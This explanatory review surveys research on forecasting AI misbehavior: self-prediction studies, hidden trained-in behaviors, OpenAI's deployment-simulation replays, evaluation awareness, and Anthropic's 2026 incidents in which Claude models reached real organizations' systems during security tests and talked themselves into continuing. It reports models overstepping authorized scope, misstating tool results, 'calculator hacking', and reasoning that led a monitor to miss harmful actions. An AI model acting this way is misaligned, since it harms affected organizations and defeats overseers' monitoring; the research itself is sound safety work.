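When models had only a description, their predictions about themselves averaged 19 percentage points below the measured rates, and 42 points below for forbidden tools. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their answers were 15 points lower about themselves than about AI agents in general. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their answers were 7 points higher about themselves, so a general tendency toward low numbers does not explain both differences.

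The word "you" seems to change what kind of answer a model gives. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar found that models tended to answer the question about themselves with a policy, such as "I would not", and the general one with an estimate of frequency. Explaining exactly what the test counted as misconduct could also lower a model's predictions about itself. One Gemini model's average prediction for choosing wrong answers that earn more points fell from 75% to zero.

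A model might be able to predict its own behavior but not report it truthfully. To test this, the researchers used a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects. The model reports only how many actions on a list it would take, and the researchers compare its totals with and without the sensitive action on the list. The difference gives an estimate for the sensitive action without the model having to admit to it, but on the smaller models these estimates had an average correlation of zero with behavior.

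Adding a fixed correction to the answers would not work either, because the gap between personal and general answers ranged from 6 to 32 points across the six harmful behaviors. For forbidden tools, even the general answers were 35 points too low.

### A described choice and a real one

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answer about a scenario may be a poor guide to what an agent built on that model would do. An agent has a scaffold, the software that feeds information to the model, carries out its commands and stores its memory. They say the scaffold changes what the model reads, what it can do, how its surroundings respond, and how it processes information.

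In their example of a questionnaire, the model reads that it works inside an AI company, that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself. It then has to say whether it would. A real agent in that position might see chat messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, a cheerful email about a new model version, and a folder of deployment instructions. It would have to work out for itself that the email concerns its own replacement and that copying is possible. (A question put to a model in the middle of an incident would at least come with the real inputs.)

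An agent also acts through many small steps, each of which may look harmless, and adjusts them as results come back. Its scaffold may prompt it to plan and may carry over information from earlier work. The support company's successor could sincerely answer that it would never delete the only copy of a customer's records. But during a routine cleanup it might see only an account number and a delete command, and delete the records without checking for a backup.

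Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's most direct evidence is that models that refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents. They also cite an experiment in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Some of their other evidence is weaker for this purpose. For instance, tools and planning software make models more capable, but that doesn't show that models' answers about harm are wrong. They acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary.

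Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that the gap between a described situation and a real one is only part of the problem. Even when models saw the exact items, their predictions about themselves scored an average of about 0.31 on the five single-turn evaluations and 0.14 on the four agentic ones. A score of 0.31 is low for tests in which the models saw everything that defined the situation. The lower agentic score fits the argument about scaffolds, although forecasting a long interaction from its opening is hard for anyone.

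Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend testing agents in realistic environments. They would accept a questionnaire if it could identify, across a range of scaffolds and situations, models that researchers had trained to have a known dangerous tendency. But realism is difficult to achieve. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write new scenarios from each description and ran the tested models in them. The results correlated with behavior in the original tests at only 0.14 on average, though the correlation was 0.56 for blackmail and similar acts. When the model writing the scenarios was also given the original blackmail material, the correlation fell to 0.27. The new scenarios copied the format but rarely recreated the pressure that had led to harm.

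### Predicting a single reply

Models have done better at predicting small features of a single reply. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models on 30,000 examples of their own behavior, with questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" They also trained a second model to predict the first model's behavior from the same data. On new kinds of prompts, Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o.

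Binder and colleagues interpret this advantage as introspection, meaning a model's access to facts about itself that it could not have derived from its training data. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the advantage could instead come from differences between the two models. For example, Llama might find Llama-like answers easier to learn. A further experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers this objection. They trained the self-predicting GPT-4o to imitate another model's replies, without asking it about its new behavior during this training. On prompts where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%.

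"Looking Inward" suggests that the model internally works out its reply and then reports the requested feature. This would explain why models could not predict the length of a reply or the name of a main character in a story they would write. A model's advantage over another model in predicting its own behavior also disappeared for a behavior closer to safety, changing an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own changes with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

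### Why training moves the target

Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four newer models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy about single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its descriptions of itself and its measured rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesize that a model computes something about its next reply whenever it reads a prompt, so training can teach it to report the result. The model doesn't compute a rate across many situations in any single reading.

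They also trained models directly on their own measured rates. The models learned to predict the behavior in question, a tendency to favor the answer "yes", but the training also changed that behavior, by an average of 27 percentage points in Llama and 5 in Gemma. If the support company trains the successor to report that it deletes 5% of accounts, the training adjusts the same weights that govern its deletions. Afterwards it might delete 2% while still reporting 5%, and training it to say 2% could change the rate again. An evaluator would therefore have to measure the behavior again after training, which asking the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

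Some of Llama's apparent gain in self-knowledge on the bias evaluation arose because training had made it more typical. The correlation between its descriptions of itself and its own behavior rose by 0.22 after training, but the correlation between those descriptions and other models' behavior also rose, by 0.13. Only the remaining 0.09 could reflect better self-knowledge.

### Reports of trained-in behavior

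In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) studied copies of Qwen3-14B with seven hidden behaviors. One copy replied in French when a rare marker appeared in the prompt, and another added poisonous ingredients to fish recipes. The copies generally didn't mention these behaviors when asked about themselves.

Kutsyk and Zieliński used a copy's special training data and ordinary prompts to find a direction in its activations for the hidden behavior, much as Angell and colleagues had found one for refusing. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to keep that direction active while the model answered general questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" The training also encouraged the model to describe the behavior in English instead of performing it.

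On average across the seven behaviors and a control, at least one of five answers named the right behavior for 66% of the questions. An earlier method, which learns from a collection of other models, scored 39%. Confident false reports made up 29% of answers, compared with 59% for the earlier method. The 66% is a generous measure because if each answer had an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one of five would be right 67% of the time.

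The reports seem to depend on what a model has learned and not just on its data. During training on the French behavior, the model gave correct reports on at most 8% of questions while the behavior was absent or weak, and on more than 50% once it had learned the behavior. This makes the method useful to a company checking its own model, but it requires the model's weights and special training data. An auditor who doesn't already know the answer must separate true reports from many false ones, and the method does not estimate how often the behavior would occur.

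### Stated preferences and later choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) applied this distinction to five unnamed frontier models. They asked each model which it preferred in every pairing of 72 potential donation recipients. In separate conversations, they asked which of the two a user should donate to. The rankings from the two sets of answers correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice when they ranked the recipients low.

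These preferences had much less effect on the models' work. When correct answers to reading questions would supposedly earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point. The others showed no effect or weak signs of the opposite effect. Slama and colleagues found no effect on agentic tasks, but they had too few runs to detect a small one. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, found that when an agentic task led to a donation, models' persistence depended on the recipient.

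Recommending a recipient is very close to naming a preferred one, which probably helps explain the high correlations. Other studies found weaker links when the later choice was less similar. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences estimated from questionnaires did not carry over directly to strategic games. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) predicted 94% of seven models' held-out choices between outcomes, but described a gap between such preferences and behavior. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show that the size of such gaps depends on how researchers ask, and warn against relying on forced choices between two options.

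### Whether the results conflict

Most of these results are compatible because the studies asked models to report different things. A model can predict the second character of its reply, recommend the charity it said it preferred, or describe a behavior that an adapter keeps active, and still be unable to predict how often it would break an airline's rules. Blandfort and Pawar's own replication found that models could predict the second character but not how often they would break the rules.

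The studies also used different comparisons. Slama and colleagues tested whether a model's stated preferences predicted its advice, but not whether another model's preferences would have predicted it equally well. If most models like the same charities, the correlation could be high without any self-knowledge, though the prediction would be just as accurate. Blandfort and Pawar found that predictions from the exact items added a little information beyond other models' behavior. This could reflect some self-knowledge, but they caution that it could also come from reading the items well.

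The distinction matters most for an unusual model. Suppose 99 of 100 support agents would never delete an account without permission, one often would, and all 100 say they never would. Their answers are right 99% of the time but don't help identify the dangerous agent. Blandfort and Pawar advise evaluators who cannot measure a behavior directly to use measurements from a similar model, or to show the model the exact items and ask it about AI agents in general. Either method would let the support company forecast what such agents usually do, but not whether the successor is an exception.

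## Forecasting a new model's behaviour by replaying real conversations

The company can check whether the successor is an exception by running it on requests that customers have sent. Web companies faced a similar problem before language models existed. They wanted to know how a changed system would do with real users before any of them used it.

### A forerunner in advertising

Bottou and colleagues studied the thresholds an advertisement has to pass to appear above Bing's search results instead of beside them. Testing each proposed threshold on live users would typically have taken a couple of months. Instead, they had the existing system multiply its thresholds on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They recorded 22 million pages over five weeks. To estimate the effects of lower thresholds, they gave more weight to the pages with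 low multipliers. They could reweight the same pages to estimate the effects of many other settings.

They checked the method on a second group of pages, where they actually lowered the thresholds by about 18%. The numbers of ads shown and clicked and the revenue closely matched the estimates. A comparison with a third group, which had no random variation, showed that the variation slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

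Bottou and colleagues asked what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". Irrelevant ads may earn clicks today but teach people to ignore ads in future. They assigned pages rather than people to the groups, so no user saw a consistent change to react to. The check therefore confirmed the estimates only for the case where users don't adapt.

### How deployment simulation works

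OpenAI has since developed deployment simulation, a way to forecast a language model's behavior from conversations with its predecessor. Williams and colleagues describe the method in five steps.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep the prefix, up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
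4. Fix the instructions for an automatic grader, and use it to measure how often each misbehavior occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The forecasts need no importance weights because the new model writes the replies itself. The evaluator also doesn't need to know what the user would do next, because the grader judges only the reply and, for some categories, the reasoning behind it. The method therefore meets Bottou and colleagues' condition for replaying, which is that the evaluator knows every step between the change and the measurement.

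The prefixes remain off-policy because the old model wrote the earlier replies in them, and the users were responding to those replies. Suppose 10% of the support company's old conversations contain an angry customer, and the successor is rude in 3% of its replies to angry customers but never otherwise. The replay would forecast a rudeness rate of 0.3%. If the successor gives better first answers, so that only 2% of its own conversations contain an angry customer, the true rate will be 0.06%, a fifth of the forecast.

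In principle, importance weights for the earlier replies could correct part of this error. But over several long replies, those weights would become as extreme as the ones for language-model agents, and they still wouldn't account for users who bring new kinds of requests. Williams and colleagues leave the prefixes unweighted and measure the resulting error.

### Forecasts for four models

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. They used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They excluded business accounts, programming agents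 and conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover those uses.

The simplest test was to predict whether each misbehavior would become more or less common with the new model. The replays were compared with a set of difficult prompts, drawn from real use, that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these prompts in its published safety reports, but they cover only nine of the 20 categories. For rates in those nine categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. Across all 20 categories, the replays correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

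The 92% and 54% figures are based on 13 cases, of which the replays predicted 12 correctly and the difficult prompts 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any of these prompts, so they predicted no change. Without those three cases, the scores would be 9 and 7 out of 10. When smaller changes are included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

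The replays also forecast the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is high partly because some misbehaviors are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 between the forecasts and the actual rates, but using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would give 0.87. The median error is about 1.5-fold either way.

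### Where the forecasts failed

Before looking at GPT-5.4's actual rates, the researchers committed to testing whether the replays would predict them better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. The replays did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the replays would occur about two times in three.

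The test scored each forecast rate $p$ by how improbable it made the observed count. If the grader found $K$ cases in $N$ conversations, the score was

$$-\frac1N\big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

and lower was better. Errors on common misbehaviors affect this score most. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
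|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning calls untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate for tool results tripled, and the replays predicted almost exactly that increase. The gain from this forecast roughly canceled the loss on untrue facts. Most of the remaining loss came from calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

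They also point out that the replays did better where rates had changed a lot. The replays beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. Large changes are the ones a company most needs to know about. But an evaluator deciding on a release can't yet know which categories will fall into which group, and so has to use all 20 forecasts.

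The forecasts also went through several versions. The first predated GPT-5.4's release. The researchers then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes. One had weakened the difficult-prompts method, and the other had made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were.

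| Version | p-value against unchanged rates | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but with outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last figure is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The comparison with difficult prompts is therefore encouraging but inconclusive. None of the three versions was clearly better than assuming no change.

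However, a forecast that assumes no change can never predict a new kind of misbehavior. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran their automatic search on a simulated release of that model, the search found the behavior, though none of the old conversations contained it. This is one fairly common behavior that they already knew about, so the result shows that the search can work but not how often it would miss something.

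### Old prefixes or an unfaithful environment

A forecast can be wrong because the old prefixes differ from the conversations the new model will have, or because the test environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a second replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own conversations. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be GPT-5.4's rate of some misbehavior on GPT-5.2's prefixes, which is the forecast. Let $r_{\text{own}}$ be its rate on its own prefixes, and $r$ its actual rate in use. Then

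$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r}=\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{own}}}\times\frac{r_{\text{own}}}{r}.$$

The first ratio on the right compares two replays in the same environment, so only the prefixes differ. The second compares a replay with reality for the same model and source of prefixes, so it isolates the effect of the environment. Suppose the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000, the second replay gave 8, and the actual rate was 20. The old prefixes raised the forecast by a factor of 1.25, and the environment lowered it by a factor of 2.5. The errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast at half the actual rate.

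The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch, since fixed, between the software that generated the replays and the software in the real product. This is better than the opposite result, because engineers can improve a test environment but can't obtain a new model's conversations before its release.

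A company can check its environment in advance by having the old model answer prefixes from its own past conversations and comparing the results with that model's known rates. This would miss a fault that affects only the new model, such as one in a tool the old model rarely used.

The split applies to one upgrade, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, between models that people used in much the same way. Williams and colleagues caution that it isn't evidence the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Even without a new model, the mix of conversations shifts. For the typical category, the misbehavior rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have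 been better.

### Does the model recognize a test?

OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Replays should reduce this awareness because their prefixes come from real users.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others oversee or score the model.

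| Measure | Standard tests | Replays | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | Within 2.6-fold of real use | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.8% to 76% | Within 2.6-fold of real use | 0.12% |

The separate copy usually recognized tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

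In these replays, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. A new model continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and models can sometimes detect that they didn't write the text in their own turns. In the main study, when GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use. The small difference is somewhat reassuring, but these rates leave out any cases where the model detected signs of an evaluation without mentioning them in its reasoning.

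Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, although we might expect a model to behave better when it recognizes a test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. For example, an agent might continue despite a warning if it thinks the test measures persistence, but stop if it thinks the test measures caution.

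Standard tests can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and a general correction for evaluation awareness would not fix both errors. Replaying real conversations avoids giving the model an artificial setting to interpret.

### Simulating the tools

An agent's reply may involve hundreds of tool calls, such as reading files, running programs or sending network requests. The evaluator needs a way to return results for those calls. The files and services have often changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

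Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI's own staff using GPT-5.4 as a programming agent, with the unreleased GPT-5.5 taking over for the final turn. The simulator had four aids:

- the original record, so that an identical call could get an identical response, including any temporary failures
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
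- a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

To measure realism, they showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated final turn in random order and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated turn for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

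A judge that can only guess has found no difference, but a better judge might find one. The researchers had also refined the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, though they strengthened the judge as well. Replaying GPT-5.4's own records with GPT-5.4 gives more direct evidence. OpenAI says the resulting misbehavior rates were "just about" within the margin of error of the real ones. The replays predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

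The original record helps less when the new model acts differently from the old one. If the successor at the support company deletes an account, the log contains no response to that command because the older agent never gave it. Because of this missing overlap, the simulator has to guess the response, and it might report "account deleted" when the real system would have asked for confirmation. Everything the successor does afterwards depends on that guess.

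### Replaying public conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations with its models. To see whether outsiders could use the method, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The average error in forecasting GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

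Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the dishonesty categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a companion analysis covering more models, in which the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a doubtful answer as certain. This makes sense, because the doubt may appear only in the reasoning.

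The public conversations represent agents' work poorly. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six categories related to tools and long tasks than for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for misalignment as a whole, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

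Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the public conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misconduct in invented conversations. Those eleven models ranked nearly the same on both measures, with a correlation of 0.97. Everyday chats may help predict how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect everyday faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

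### What old conversations cannot elicit

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure misbehavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so a replay that finds no problems does not rule out rarer ones. For these, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and using weights to correct for the oversampling, as the methods for rare answers do.

More replays won't help with requests that nobody has made yet. Suppose the support company also lets the successor issue refunds. Customers who hear about this will start asking for refunds, and some will lie to get them. The old conversations contain few such requests because the older agent couldn't grant them.

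Replay also covers long tasks poorly. Williams and colleagues replay one reply at a time, and in early experiments they found no meaningful improvement from simulating several. That may be true of the average chat but not of an agent that works for hours. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. Forecasting is meant to reduce the need to discover such failures through use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access.

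Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release can't reveal everything the forecast missed, because the same grader produces both numbers. If it overlooks a subtle deception, both will be too low and may still match. Grading some categories also depends on the model's reasoning being readable and honest. If future models hide their intentions, the measured rate of deception could fall while the true rate rises.

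OpenAI's staff produced all of these results, and nobody outside the company appears to have replicated them. Outsiders can repeat the WildChat replays, but only OpenAI has the real rates to check the results against. The company still uses the method, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it alongside monitoring of training and internal use.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week outside review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, starting in early December 2026. The announcement doesn't mention deployment simulation. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI and controls its report's conclusions. OpenAI approves the staff involved, decides on requests for further access, and may ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce cannot publish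 results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public report will cover only released models, whose behavior no longer has to be forecast.

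## Rerunning the transcripts of Anthropic's 2026 security incidents

In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a made-up target. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet. Would the models have done the same if they had known the systems were real?

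The incidents involved seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each. Claude Opus 4.7 produced four of them, and three other models produced one each: Claude Mythos 5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and an unnamed research model. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. Rerunning these transcripts shows what a model does once it is in such a situation, but not how often it gets into one.

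### Two readings of the same transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covers the first three incidents and describes them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In Anthropic's view, the models attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that those systems were part of the exercise. The evidence was mainly the models' written reasoning, in which they often described their surroundings as simulated. The research model also stopped when it recognized a real company. Anthropic took this as an encouraging sign about newer models, but cautioned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

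Outside critics replied that a model's reasoning is poor evidence of what it believes and that a model might adopt whatever belief lets it finish its task. They suggested inserting contrary thoughts into the reasoning and running several models from the same point in one transcript. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described "motivated reasoning" as a likely cause but left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real.

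On September 9 Anthropic published the results of a longer investigation and withdrew its July interpretation. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, which favored whatever justified continuing, and to recklessness. It used four methods and named weaknesses in each.

| Method | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Reading the model's reasoning | Models don't write down everything that influences them |
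| Pausing a transcript to question the model | The answers depend on the wording and may be biased |
| Translating internal activations into words | One tool can invent explanations, and the other gives only scores for single words |
| Editing a transcript and resampling | The edits and simulated tool results aren't fully realistic, and the model's earlier misconduct stays in the prefix |

Anthropic says it trusts the first two methods most because researchers have the most experience with them. But both require the model to know why it acted and report it honestly, which is the point in dispute. Reruns don't require either. Other language models graded most of the results, so Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

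### Mythos 5: suspecting and knowing

The most serious incident involved Mythos 5. To test whether the model could recognize signs of a real system, Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of them.

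Anthropic then reran the transcript from two points, one while the model was exploring what it could reach and one just before it committed to its harmful plan. Some reruns included added evidence that the systems were real, and others included evidence that they were fake. At the second point, evidence that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, whichever evidence it saw.

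The 88% includes every run in which the model mentioned that the target might be real, whether or not it was convinced. When Anthropic asked the model afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might in 17% of reruns with evidence that the target was real, 10% of unedited reruns and 3% of reruns with evidence that it was fake. These figures combine both starting points, and the difference between 17% and 10% could be due to chance. The model often noted that the target might be real without concluding that its actions might do harm.

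Adding a single line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica had a much larger effect. With that line in the latest tool result, the model never continued its original course, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same step.

The July reading was therefore partly right. Mythos 5 abandoned its plan when it received an unambiguous statement that the target was real. But it did not stop when it only had good reason to suspect this, whereas a careful person would have stopped to check. The model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. Five times, when it saw signs that they were, it reasoned that the next step would work either way, though never while it was considering a harmful action.

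The model's answers to questions also shifted in ways that the evidence does not explain. Shortly after it committed to the plan, nearly 90% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. That figure fell to around 15% about 180 actions later, and was close to zero by the time the model carried out the plan. Describing the question as a private note that the operators would not read raised the rate of acknowledgement from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it switched to saying that everything was certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or limited its actions. In one exchange it lowered its probability that the target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2%, with no new evidence except the question.

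The model's internal activations gave weaker evidence. The model's reasoning described the environment as simulated for 234 actions. For 44 of these, one tool translated the activations as a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the tool's translations are sometimes made up.

The written reasoning also made an automatic monitor less effective. Anthropic found that a system it uses to review transcripts for sabotage and recklessness would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the system to conclude that nothing was wrong. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

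### How earlier actions affect later ones

Mythos 5 may have continued partly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's turns came between the reminder and the next action.

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
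| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. It suspects that momentum also contributed to the biased reasoning.

There are at least two possible explanations. The model may give any instruction less weight as it gets older, or the model's own actions since the reminder may make similar actions more likely. Inserting three turns of harmless work after the reminder would help distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't report such a test.

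The 40% figure also comes from an unusual history. A model that stops 90% of the time right after reading the reminder would seldom continue for three more turns, so the edited prefix is off-policy, like the sentences inserted in the blackmail experiments. The 90% figure is more relevant to an operator who wants to stop a running agent.

During long tasks, the software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary, a step called compaction. If the record of its own actions kept Mythos 5 from acknowledging harm, a summary might weaken that effect. Acknowledgements fell after the first compaction but rose from almost nothing to about 40% after the second.

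Momentum also affects the reruns. Each began with a record of the model's earlier actions, so a high rate of misconduct may not show how often a model would misbehave when starting afresh.

### The research model's stop

The July interpretation relied heavily on the research model's decision to stop. But when Anthropic reran the transcript from the point where the model had recognized a real company, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original decision may have been luck rather than evidence of a disposition to stop.

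The long-run risk depends on whether successive decisions are independent. Suppose each stretch of ten actions gives the model a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping. It would then stop within 100 actions with probability

$$1-(1-0.055)^{10}\approx 43\%,$$

and within 400 actions about 90% of the time. But if a model that has talked itself into continuing once will do so every time, the chance would stay near 5.5% however long it ran. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

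Evidence that the situation was real did affect whether this model stopped. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never stopped. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model stopped every time, compared with 14% of the time with a neutral opening. This result doesn't show how often the model would reach that conclusion on its own.

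The model was less likely to think a system was real than its evidence warranted. During the incident, it spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and decided that it was a complete replica. In its reasoning, the model treated 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy that saw the items one at a time put the figure at 66%. In replays of this stage, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. When it saw only unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it left them alone but always looked for others that might be simulated.

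Anthropic also asked the model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. The model said it would not in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225 cases, it then continued its task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

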